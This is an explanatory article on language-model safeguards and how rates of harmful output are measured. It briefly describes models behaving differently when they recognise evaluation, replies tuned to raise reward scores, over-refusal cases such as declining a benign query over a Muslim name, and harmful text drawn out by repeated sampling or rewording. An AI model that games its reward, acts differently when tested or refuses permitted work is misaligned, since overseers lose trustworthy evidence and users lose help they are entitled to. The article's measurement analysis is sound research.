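# Built-in safeguards in language models and the rate of harmful generated text

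## What built-in safeguards are and what is claimed for them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. The models learn from text that people wrote, which includes threats, fraudulent letters and bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore train their models further to refuse requests for harmful material, or to answer without the harmful part. This trained behaviour is called a built-in safeguard, or model-level safeguard. Developers say that it works, but their exact claims vary by company and are often narrower than they first sound.

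"Harmful" has no agreed boundary. In practice a company or research team writes a policy or grading rubric, and generated text that breaks it counts as harmful. These policies differ a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 covers tests in 16 policy areas, including disordered eating and illegal drugs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) ties refusals more closely to the criminal law, describing a model trained to refuse requests "with a clear intent to violate the law". Asking for tips on extreme fasting breaks no law, so it could count as harmful under the first policy but not the second. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) use a broader definition in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They count inaccurate information as a harm, along with toxic or biased text and text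 that serves malicious users. Refusals mainly address malicious use, so unintentionally false answers, such as those about medicine, need other remedies.

### How a model comes to write harmful text

Training starts with a vast collection of text, much of it scraped from the open internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Developers call this stage pre-training. To write, the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If x is the text so far and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of a continuation, the probability of the whole continuation y is a product:

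P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

At this stage, before any training in how to behave, the model is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, which doesn't always mean answering a question. Given "How do I get a wine stain out of a carpet?", a base model may produce a method or four more household questions, since lists of questions are common online. Given the first half of a racist forum post, it will probably produce something like the second half. The training objective rewards whatever is probable after the preceding words, and a cruel sentence can be as probable as a kind one. Ji and colleagues liken these systems to "improv machines" that are good at reproducing patterns but have no built-in check on whether the result is useful, correct or harmful.

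Later training, which developers call post-training, changes the probabilities but not the mechanism. After it, a model asked for a bomb recipe is likely to begin a refusal and unlikely to begin the recipe, but the probability of the recipe never reaches zero. Ji and colleagues therefore judge success mostly by how often a model produces undesirable text, and warn that no available technique can guarantee that it never will.

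### Safeguards trained into the model

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter the training data. Before pre-training, the developer removes unwanted documents, for instance by keyword or with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. A model whose training data never contained a certain word is very unlikely to write that word. Filtering is less precise at full scale, because the data for a large model can run to hundreds of terabytes, which even its developers cannot fully inspect, and nobody can easily predict how removing some of it will change the finished model. Ji and colleagues cite one experiment in which filtering made a model less likely to generate harmful text but also worse on standard tests of ability. They also cite evidence that keyword filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. Filtering is also difficult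 because harm often depends on context, as with a toxicology chapter that could help either a doctor or a poisoner.

The other methods belong to post-training, and they include refusal training in the strict sense, which trains a model to decline or redirect certain requests. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a good reply, and trains the model to predict those replies token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training of this type, on demonstrations of appropriate replies to both benign and harmful queries. The benign queries are needed because a model that saw only refusals would tend to refuse acceptable requests too, a fault usually called over-refusal. For example, a badly trained model can refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine programming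 task. The weakness of the method is that someone has to supply good replies for an endless variety of situations.

In preference training, people judge replies instead of writing them, which is less work. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several replies to a request and human raters rank them according to guidelines. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The first model then writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. If the raters marked down dangerous answers, the model produces fewer of them. However, the model learns to raise its score, which only approximates what the raters wanted. Ji and colleagues note that a poorly designed feedback process can teach a model to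 get high scores with replies that users would not prefer.

Human ratings are also slow and expensive, and some developers replace part of them with judgments by other models. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a model evaluates and revises replies using a written list of principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", a public document. The company still pays workers on outside platforms to choose between replies and to attack the model in tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, found no meaningful change in the training summary for Claude Fable 5.2, a November 2026 model. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 likewise reports that the company used both human and synthetic reward signals.

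In a newer approach, developers train a model to apply the relevant rules of a written policy to a request in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before replying. For Grok 4.20, xAI first fine-tuned the model on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries to sharpen the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI credits reasoning with helping its models follow specific policies and resist attempts to get round them.

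Meta made the same change with Muse Spark, a model it introduced in April 2026. It had trained earlier models to handle scenarios one by one, for example by refusing or by pointing to a trusted source, and found this hard to scale. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company rewrote its guidelines for Muse Spark as testable principles and trained the model on both the rules and the reasons behind them. Meta expects this to help in situations that no rule anticipated. That is plausible, but only tests on unfamiliar requests can confirm it.

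Safe completion trains a model to help as far as policy allows and to leave out the harmful part. Earlier refusal training largely sorted requests into those to answer and those to decline, which works badly when the same words can come from a worried parent or from someone planning a poisoning. If asked how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, a model trained for safe completion might give the dose limit on the label, describe the signs of an overdose and urge a call to a poison line, but omit anything that would help a person take a fatal amount. In training, the developer scores the reply rather than the request, and a useful answer scores well only if it stays within policy. OpenAI's main test measure, the safe completion rate, is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under OpenAI's safety policies. An outright refusal also passes this test,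 so developers need a separate count of over-refusals to identify a model that is merely unhelpful.

A trained boundary can differ between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a more conservative boundary when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk, and built stricter behaviour for users under 18 into post-training. Both are model-level safeguards because they work through the model's trained behaviour, even though they rely on information about the user from outside the model.

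### Instructions and filters around the model

Most people use a model through a product, which usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. These can include safety instructions, such as how to respond to a user who mentions suicide. A system prompt changes the model's replies without changing the model itself, and a company can rewrite it quickly, but it depends on the model having learned to follow instructions. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* calls system instructions potentially highly effective, but warns that the model may not follow them and that determined attackers may still succeed. It advises business customers to combine them with content filters.

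Content filters are system-level safeguards, meaning they are placed around the model. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. xAI gave Grok 4.1 input filters that reject several classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons. To the user, an input filter's rejection can look much like a refusal by the model, though the model never received the request. Other system-level safeguards include monitoring, age checks, parental controls and handing risky requests to a different model. xAI says it never hands risky requests to a different model with Grok 4.6.

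Filters may also be absent. Developers who build on Gemini can set Google's filter to block text that scores low, medium or high for harm, or only text that scores high. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A developer who leaves it off relies on the model's training, the system prompt, and any other protections the developer adds.

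The layers can vary independently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. For the earlier Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results in two configurations. One is the model on the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends it requests, with no system prompt. The other is the model on the consumer site claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. Neither includes production safeguards such as real-time probes. Because the API configuration also has no system prompt, its figure comes closest to measuring the built-in safeguard alone.

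Company statements do not always separate these layers clearly. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes the company's "most basic safeguard" against malicious use as training and instructing its public models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent. The instructions are presumably in the system prompt, so a figure for the two together cannot show what training achieved. The difference matters for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The download does not include filters that run on the developer's servers. It does include the trained behaviour, but whoever has the model can train it again.

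### What developers claim

Companies make most of their safety claims in system cards or model cards, which describe a new model's training and testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests drawn from real use and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. OpenAI also claims that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, and calls the combined result a Pareto improvement, meaning that neither aim was sacrificed for the other. Refusals of harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

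OpenAI's claim concerns only the model's own behaviour on hard cases, relative to one earlier model. The company built its main test set around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and it cautions that error rates on those conversations do not represent average traffic. It also ran the tests without system-level safeguards.

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the model's reply did not further the harm. In July 2026, it reported "high harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5 on single requests, with over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1 rarely over-refused but had a somewhat lower harmless response rate on single requests than recent Claude models. So a company can report a high rate without reporting an improvement, and newer models do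 not always do better than older ones.

Google's statement resembles OpenAI's in form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports that the model outperforms Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". The safety scores behind the statement are changes relative to the older model, so they don't show how often either model produced harmful text. They also come from automated evaluations, in which an autograder (a model or classifier that labels replies as harmful or not) usually replaces a human judge, and its errors become errors in the score. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for several later models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

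Meta makes a broader claim about Muse Spark, which it tested before and after applying protections. It concludes that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The announcement gives no rate, although Meta says it tracks how often attempts to defeat the safeguards succeed and tries to get that number as low as possible.

xAI's statements mix findings with aims. In September 2025, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that its measures could "curtail a majority of the risk" and that the model presented a low risk of malicious use. Risk is a wider notion than the frequency of harmful text, since it also takes in how severe the harm would be, and a majority may be anything above half. For Grok 4.20 the comparable passage is a statement of purpose: xAI trains the model to refuse clearly unlawful requests without over-refusing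 sensitive or controversial ones. Whether the training achieved this is a matter for the tests.

### Three different claims

These statements make two kinds of claim that need quite different evidence, though they can easily sound like one reassurance. A third claim, often made alongside them, needs yet another kind of evidence.

One claim is that safeguards lower the rate of harmful text. Testing it requires giving the same requests to the same model with and without its safeguards. A base model can stand in for the version without them, though it also lacks the training that makes a model answer questions. A closer match is a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic describes as including no safeguards. Meta's before-and-after testing fits this design. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol does not, because both models have safeguards, so it shows progress between releases rather than the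 effect of having safeguards.

A second claim is that the remaining rate is low. This can be false even when the first claim is true. If training cuts a model's harmful replies from 60 to 15 per hundred harmful requests, it has removed three quarters of them, but few people would call the remaining rate low.

Whether a rate is "low" also depends on its denominator. The harmless response rate covers only harmful requests, whereas the production rate is how often harmful text appears in real use of a released model, usually per 100,000 replies. For example, a hypothetical model that fails on 5% of harmful requests would produce 5 harmful replies to these requests per 100,000 replies overall if one request in a thousand were harmful, and 500 if one in ten were. Neither figure includes harmful replies to harmless requests. Test scores may also be a poor guide to real use because a model may recognise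 that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment tests for Astra.

The third claim is that generated text is safer than text written by people. Supporting it requires a sample of human writing, produced for comparable purposes and graded under the same policy. None of the five companies makes this claim in the statements above, and it does not follow from the other two. A model could have a low rate of harmful text in office emails and still have a higher rate than office workers, because they seldom write threats. On an abusive forum, even a model with mediocre safeguards could easily have a lower rate than the regular users.

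The rate of harmful replies doesn't measure how much damage each one does. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with sources they already have. A bomb recipe counts as harmful text under almost any policy, but its marginal risk depends partly on what a search engine would have returned. Ji and colleagues called for research comparing models with search engines in this way as early as 2023.

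## Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

Two careful teams can test the same model and report very different rates of harmful text. One may count only slurs while the other also counts bad medical advice, or one may report the share of replies that are harmful while the other reports the share of users who receive them. The result also depends on which requests the model receives and what the team compares it with. A figure such as "0.2% harmful" is hard to interpret without these details.

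### What counts as harmful

Abusive language, such as slurs and threats, is the simplest thing to count because a classifier can often spot it without seeing the request. But polite text can also be harmful. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat models innocuous sentences to complete and varied the name in each. When the sentence was about a parent called John who had just signed the kids up for something, the model suggested a fun art class. When the parent was called Mohammed, the largest model refused, on the grounds that it could not suggest activities that might promote violence. The researchers judged 3% to 9% of replies, depending on the model, to be harmful refusals. A toxicity classifier of the type Meta had used classified none of these refusals as toxic.

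Testers can instead count replies that help someone do what a policy forbids. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, takes this approach. Its policy on violent crime allows a reply to describe such crimes but not to enable, encourage or endorse them. This definition suits refusal training, which targets the same requests, but it does not settle whether a reply must be capable of doing harm to count. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that complied with a request for fake news by writing an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The story would fool nobody. In their own grading, they adjusted the standard to the stakes, counting instructions for weapons or hacking even if they would not work, but counting fake news only if it was plausibly harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they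 reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

Neither approach covers harm that the user didn't request, such as when a parent asks for a child's dose of a medicine and gets the wrong one. The request gives the model no reason to refuse. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on written questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate the possible actions in each case. Depending on the model, following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the model left out something the patient needed. *AILuminate* would miss these errors because its graders check medical advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy.

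The best way to measure whether refusal training works is to count how often a model gives help it is supposed to refuse. Harmful text that users didn't ask for is a worse measure, because experts have to grade it and it reflects the model's competence as much as its safeguards. But a company that says without qualification that its model rarely writes harmful text needs to have counted both.

### Replies, conversations or users

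Replies are the easiest unit to count, since a grader can judge each one separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), used graders that labelled only the final reply in each conversation. Counting replies has a weakness, though, because safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many more messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. If a conversation has 49 good replies and then one that encourages self-harm, only 2% of its replies are harmful, even though the conversation as a whole is harmful.

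Counting users instead of messages gives a different figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of weekly users. These figures measure users' distress rather than harmful replies, but the share of users who receive a harmful reply can likewise be higher than the share of replies that are harmful. Counting users also lets testers account for advice that is safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm to a particular user separately from its severity, so advice to take on major debt scores worse when the user has no income. But testers must then link each person's conversations and know something about that person's life, which is hard to do without invading privacy.

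A user can also ask the same thing repeatedly. If each reply has probability p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose 392 because researchers in an earlier study had allowed one attack method 392 replies per request and a rival method only one, then concluded that the first was more effective. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

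The share of requests that draw harmful text can depend heavily on how many replies are sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. With one reply per request, 1.6% of the requests drew harmful text. With 10,000 replies each, 74.0% drew it at least once. The lower figure is closer to what a casual user would see, and the higher one shows what a very persistent user or a program could extract.

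### Which requests to test

*AILuminate* uses 1,000 requests in each of its 12 hazard categories, so defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction, however often people ask about either. This gives testers enough data on rare but grave requests. OpenAI favours hard cases for its main safety tests, and these help show whether a new model has fixed an old model's mistakes. Neither approach can measure how often harmful text appears in ordinary use.

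Testers need a random sample of real requests for that. Williams and colleagues drew one from ChatGPT, but it left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Harmful requests may also be so rare in a random sample that testers need a huge number of conversations to find enough of them. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million.

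Testers also have to check that their "harmful" requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The same set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such questions will get a bad score even though its behavior is acceptable.

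The rate of harmful replies also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When they asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 45%. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, but it shows that results from one phrasing can be a poor guide to how a model handles a topic.

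### How the mix of requests changes the rate

The overall rate of harmful text depends on how common each kind of request is and how often that kind draws harmful text. If qₖ is the share of requests that belong to kind k, and hₖ is the probability that a request of that kind draws harmful text, the overall rate R is

R = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of requests seek harm, and that safeguards cut the rate of harmful replies to those requests from 80% to 5%. The other 99% of requests get harmful replies 0.1% of the time, with or without safeguards. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.90%, without safeguards, and 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.15%, with them. Now suppose that the same model serves a different group of users, who seek harm in 20% of their requests.

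| | 1% of requests seek harm | 20% of requests seek harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rate without safeguards | 0.90% | 16.08% |
| Overall rate with safeguards | 0.15% | 1.08% |
| Relative reduction | 83% | 93% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.75 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The relative reduction is the share of harmful replies that the safeguards remove. It is 94% in both columns for requests that seek harm, but only 83% overall in the first column, because the safeguards do not reduce harmful replies to ordinary requests. Those replies make up about two thirds of the harmful replies that remain. Even if the model refused every request that sought harm, the overall rate would fall only to about 0.10%.

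The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates. The safeguards prevent 750 harmful replies per 100,000 replies in the first column and 15,000 in the second. The model with safeguards in the second column has a higher overall rate than the model without safeguards in the first. So a difference between two products' overall rates may be due more to their users than to their safeguards.

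Estimates of a single change's effect can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real use. On a test built from hard cases, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. Unsatisfactory replies on that test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 65 percentage points, or 89% in relative terms. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. These figures can all be correct because they involve different conversations, graders and comparisons.

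### What to compare the rate with

The best way to measure what safeguards achieve is to compare a model with the same model without them, because nothing else differs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows why matching the models matters, although both methods it compares are safeguards. The OpenAI researchers trained two models that were alike except that one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5, which differed in the same way but in many others too. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the matched models were about equally safe, while GPT-5 was much safer than o3. Anyone who saw only the product results might have credited safe completion with the whole improvement. The researchers suggest that the method works especially well in stronger models, which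 may be true, but GPT-5's other changes could also explain the result.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is more practical, and it helps a customer decide whether to upgrade. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial requests to four models and later to their successors. Harmful replies became more common in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and less common in those from Mistral and Alibaba. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused less often, which may account for some of the increase.

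A claim that models are safer than people needs a comparison with human-written text. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist doctors write plans for cases from their benchmark, and found that even the doctors who had AI help scored below the leading models working alone. The choice of people affects the result. These cases were questions that generalists had sent to specialists, so a group of specialists would probably have scored higher.

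### Weighting by severity

A simple rate gives a fake restaurant review and a recipe for nerve gas the same weight. Testers can correct for this by multiplying each term in the formula by a severity weight, sₖ, so that the total becomes the sum of qₖhₖsₖ. The choice of weights can greatly change the result. In the example where 1% of requests seek harm, safeguards cut the weighted total by 93% if harmful replies to those requests count ten times as much as harmful replies to ordinary ones. If the weights are reversed, perhaps because the ordinary requests are medical and the harm-seeking ones are for rude limericks, the cut is only 42%.

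*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, scores each reply as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E is how usable the reply is and N is how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. Yuan and colleagues used a simpler four-level scale and found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to the biology requests were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those percentages cover only the unsafe replies, so comparing the models also requires knowing how often each gave one.

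Weighting harms by severity requires value judgments, such as how many insults are as bad as one poisoning. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding which AI system to use, multiplies the probability of each failure by the loss it would cause, but acknowledges that some consequences cannot be quantified this way. It is therefore sensible to report the most serious failures separately, even when a weighted total is also given.

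### Why over-refusal belongs beside the rate

A model that refuses everything never gives forbidden assistance, so every hₖ is zero and the overall rate is zero under any weights. It would also get a perfect score on *SciHazard*. In the example where 1% of requests seek harm, such a model would prevent the remaining 149 harmful replies per 100,000 requests, but it would also refuse 99,000 acceptable requests. Testers therefore need to report over-refusal alongside the rate of harmful text.

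The refusal rate on harmful requests can't replace either figure. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of plainly harmful requests but gave harmful replies to only 2.7%. At least half of its replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, so a model with a lower refusal rate isn't necessarily more dangerous.

A plain count of over-refusals is also flawed because it treats refusing to tell a joke like refusing to help a patient in an emergency, as Gringras (2026) points out in *IatroBench*. Gringras, a physician, scores harmful omissions separately from harmful statements and weights them by the medical stakes. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get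 a prescription, but withheld a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies. When a psychiatrist asked instead, it gave one all five times. Gringras designed the scenarios to set caution against helpfulness, so they cannot show how common such omissions are.

If omissions count as harm, refusing everything no longer earns a perfect score. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser that did nothing in every case. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model in their main analysis.

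## Comparing models with and without their safeguards

Comparing a model with and without its safeguards is the most direct test of what they do. Researchers usually compare a base model with its tuned version, which its developer trained further for release. Some instead compare a released model with a copy whose safeguards no longer work. In both designs, a difference in results reflects everything that changed between the versions, which is usually more than the safeguards.

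Most of these comparisons measure toxic language, because software can score it quickly. Tuned models usually write less of it than base models, but how much less depends heavily on the test. Tuning Meta's smallest Llama 2 model reduced toxic language by about a third on one test and by 100% on another.

### Toxic text from base models

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that many later studies adapted. The researchers cut 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half and had five base models continue the first halves, or prompts. An automated scorer called Perspective API rated each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or above counted as toxic, meaning roughly rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Most web text is polite, so the researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, which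 gave them about 22,000 prompts that were themselves toxic.

Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, as did between 82% and 90% of the toxic prompts. GPT-3, by far the largest of the five models, was no better than the others, at 50% for non-toxic prompts and 87% for toxic ones.

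A user who sees only one continuation would encounter toxic text much less often than one who sees 25. A replication study, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 4.2% of single continuations by GPT-2 were toxic. If every prompt carried that risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 independent attempts. Gehman and colleagues found that 48% of non-toxic prompts did so with GPT-2. The lower figure suggests that some prompts are much riskier than others, although the two studies may have used different prompts.

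Gehman and colleagues also changed GPT-2 and tested it again, which makes their study an early example of the paired design, though none of their changes taught the model to refuse prompts. Further training on non-toxic web documents cut the share of non-toxic prompts that drew toxic text from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%, so the effect depended on the content of the extra training. Even after training on non-toxic documents, the model produced toxic text for 59% of the toxic prompts, down from 88%. Blocking a list of swear words cut the figure for non-toxic prompts only to 43%.

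### The first tuned models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, using example answers written by about 40 contractors and their rankings of the model's replies. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on a sample of the 2020 prompts. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both automated scores and human ratings. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

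That result makes sense because the contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request might be harmful, and OpenAI left refusal training for later work. InstructGPT therefore shows the effect of post-training with little or no refusal training, which made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Meta did include refusal training in its Llama 2 chat models, and its report, *Llama 2* (2023), shows a much larger difference. Meta tested the models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that probes for hate speech about different groups. The four base models wrote toxic text in 21% to 26% of cases, while their chat versions did so in at most 0.02%. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the rate fell from 24.60% to 0.01%.

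The same report covers the 7-billion-parameter versions of two rival models, Falcon and MPT. Their rates also fell after their developers trained them to follow instructions, but only from 14.53% to 7.89% for Falcon and from 22.32% to 16.33% for MPT. Meta's extensive safety training is the most likely reason its models did so much better, though the three developers' models differed in many other ways.

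Meta also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of safety training better than any comparison with a base model can. It trained six variants of Llama 2 on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour, and added between none and all of roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the safety share rose, average safety scores improved and the worst replies gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level. Only the safety data differed between the variants, so it must have caused the improvement. The scoring is the weak point, because Meta used its own reward models, the same kind of model it had used to train Llama 2.

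Each addition of safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal), which the average helpfulness score did not show. The over-refusal rate stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary requests, but was much higher on 210 harmless requests that Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as one for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is often cited for the same point. GPT-4 wrote toxic text for 0.73% of the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. But GPT-3.5 was also a tuned model, and an older and weaker one, so these figures compare two products rather than one model with and without its safeguards. The report includes a few replies from an early version of GPT-4, among them a redacted outline of how to make a bomb, but gives no toxicity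 rate for that version.

A low score on this kind of test is also harder to interpret once a model can refuse. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reported that the models sometimes declined to continue a toxic prompt and cited OpenAI's content policy. A scorer correctly rates such a reply as non-toxic, so a low score can reflect refusals to do the task as well as polite continuations.

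### More languages and stricter pairs

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 17 languages and 62 models. It used longer passages, about 400 tokens on average, and averaged the toxicity scores of ten continuations instead of looking for a single bad one. Base models had the highest average, 0.281. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 0.40 standard deviations below base models, and models with preference training scored 0.43 below. These moderate differences are between groups of models, not between each model and its own base version. The base group included some older models that no company had tuned for release, which may have widened the gap.

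Tuned models do better partly because tuning seems to make them less likely to match the tone of the prompt, especially when the prompt is highly toxic. In base models, the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65. In tuned models, it was 0.44 to 0.49 overall and below 0.2 on highly toxic prompts.

The protection varied by language. Among the multilingual models, all of which had some tuning, Hindi and Czech prompts drew highly toxic text, while Russian and Dutch prompts drew the least toxic text. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers do little safety training in Hindi. In a better-controlled part of the study, they compared models trained on the same preference data with different algorithms and found almost no difference in toxicity. This suggests that the content of the training probably matters more than the algorithm.

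Two smaller studies compare true pairs, meaning the same model with and without its safeguards. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave 2,400 prompts to four base models from Meta and Google and to their tuned versions. Most of the prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, including 1,000 chosen for being severely toxic. They used a hate speech classifier to score only the model's most likely continuation of each prompt. In all four pairs, the tuned model produced less toxic output than the base model.

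Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts from *DecodingTrust*. They describe their main measure as an average toxicity score, but it is probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text, as in the 2020 study. For Mistral's base model it reaches 99.5% on toxic prompts, while the expected maximum score is only 0.86, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

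| Model | Test | Base version | Tuned version | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen, in *Llama 2* | 21.25% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,400 prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 9.2% | 6.3% | 32% |
| Gemma 2B | 2,400 prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 5.0% | 1.1% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,400 prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 6.6% | 0.6% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400 prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 7.8% | 4.1% | 47% |
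| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues | 20.33% | 2.58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues | 98.75% | 62.79% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | Non-toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues | 21.67% | 4.67% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues | 99.50% | 79.26% | 20% |

Every row shows a reduction, even though the models, prompts and scorers differ, which is good evidence that tuning lowers the rate of toxic text. The size of the reduction varies widely. Meta's tuning of Llama 2 7B eliminated toxic text on ToxiGen but reduced it by only 32% on the 2,400 prompts. On the 100 of those prompts that concerned gender, the tuned model did worse than the untuned one, at 15% against 7%, although 100 prompts is a small sample.

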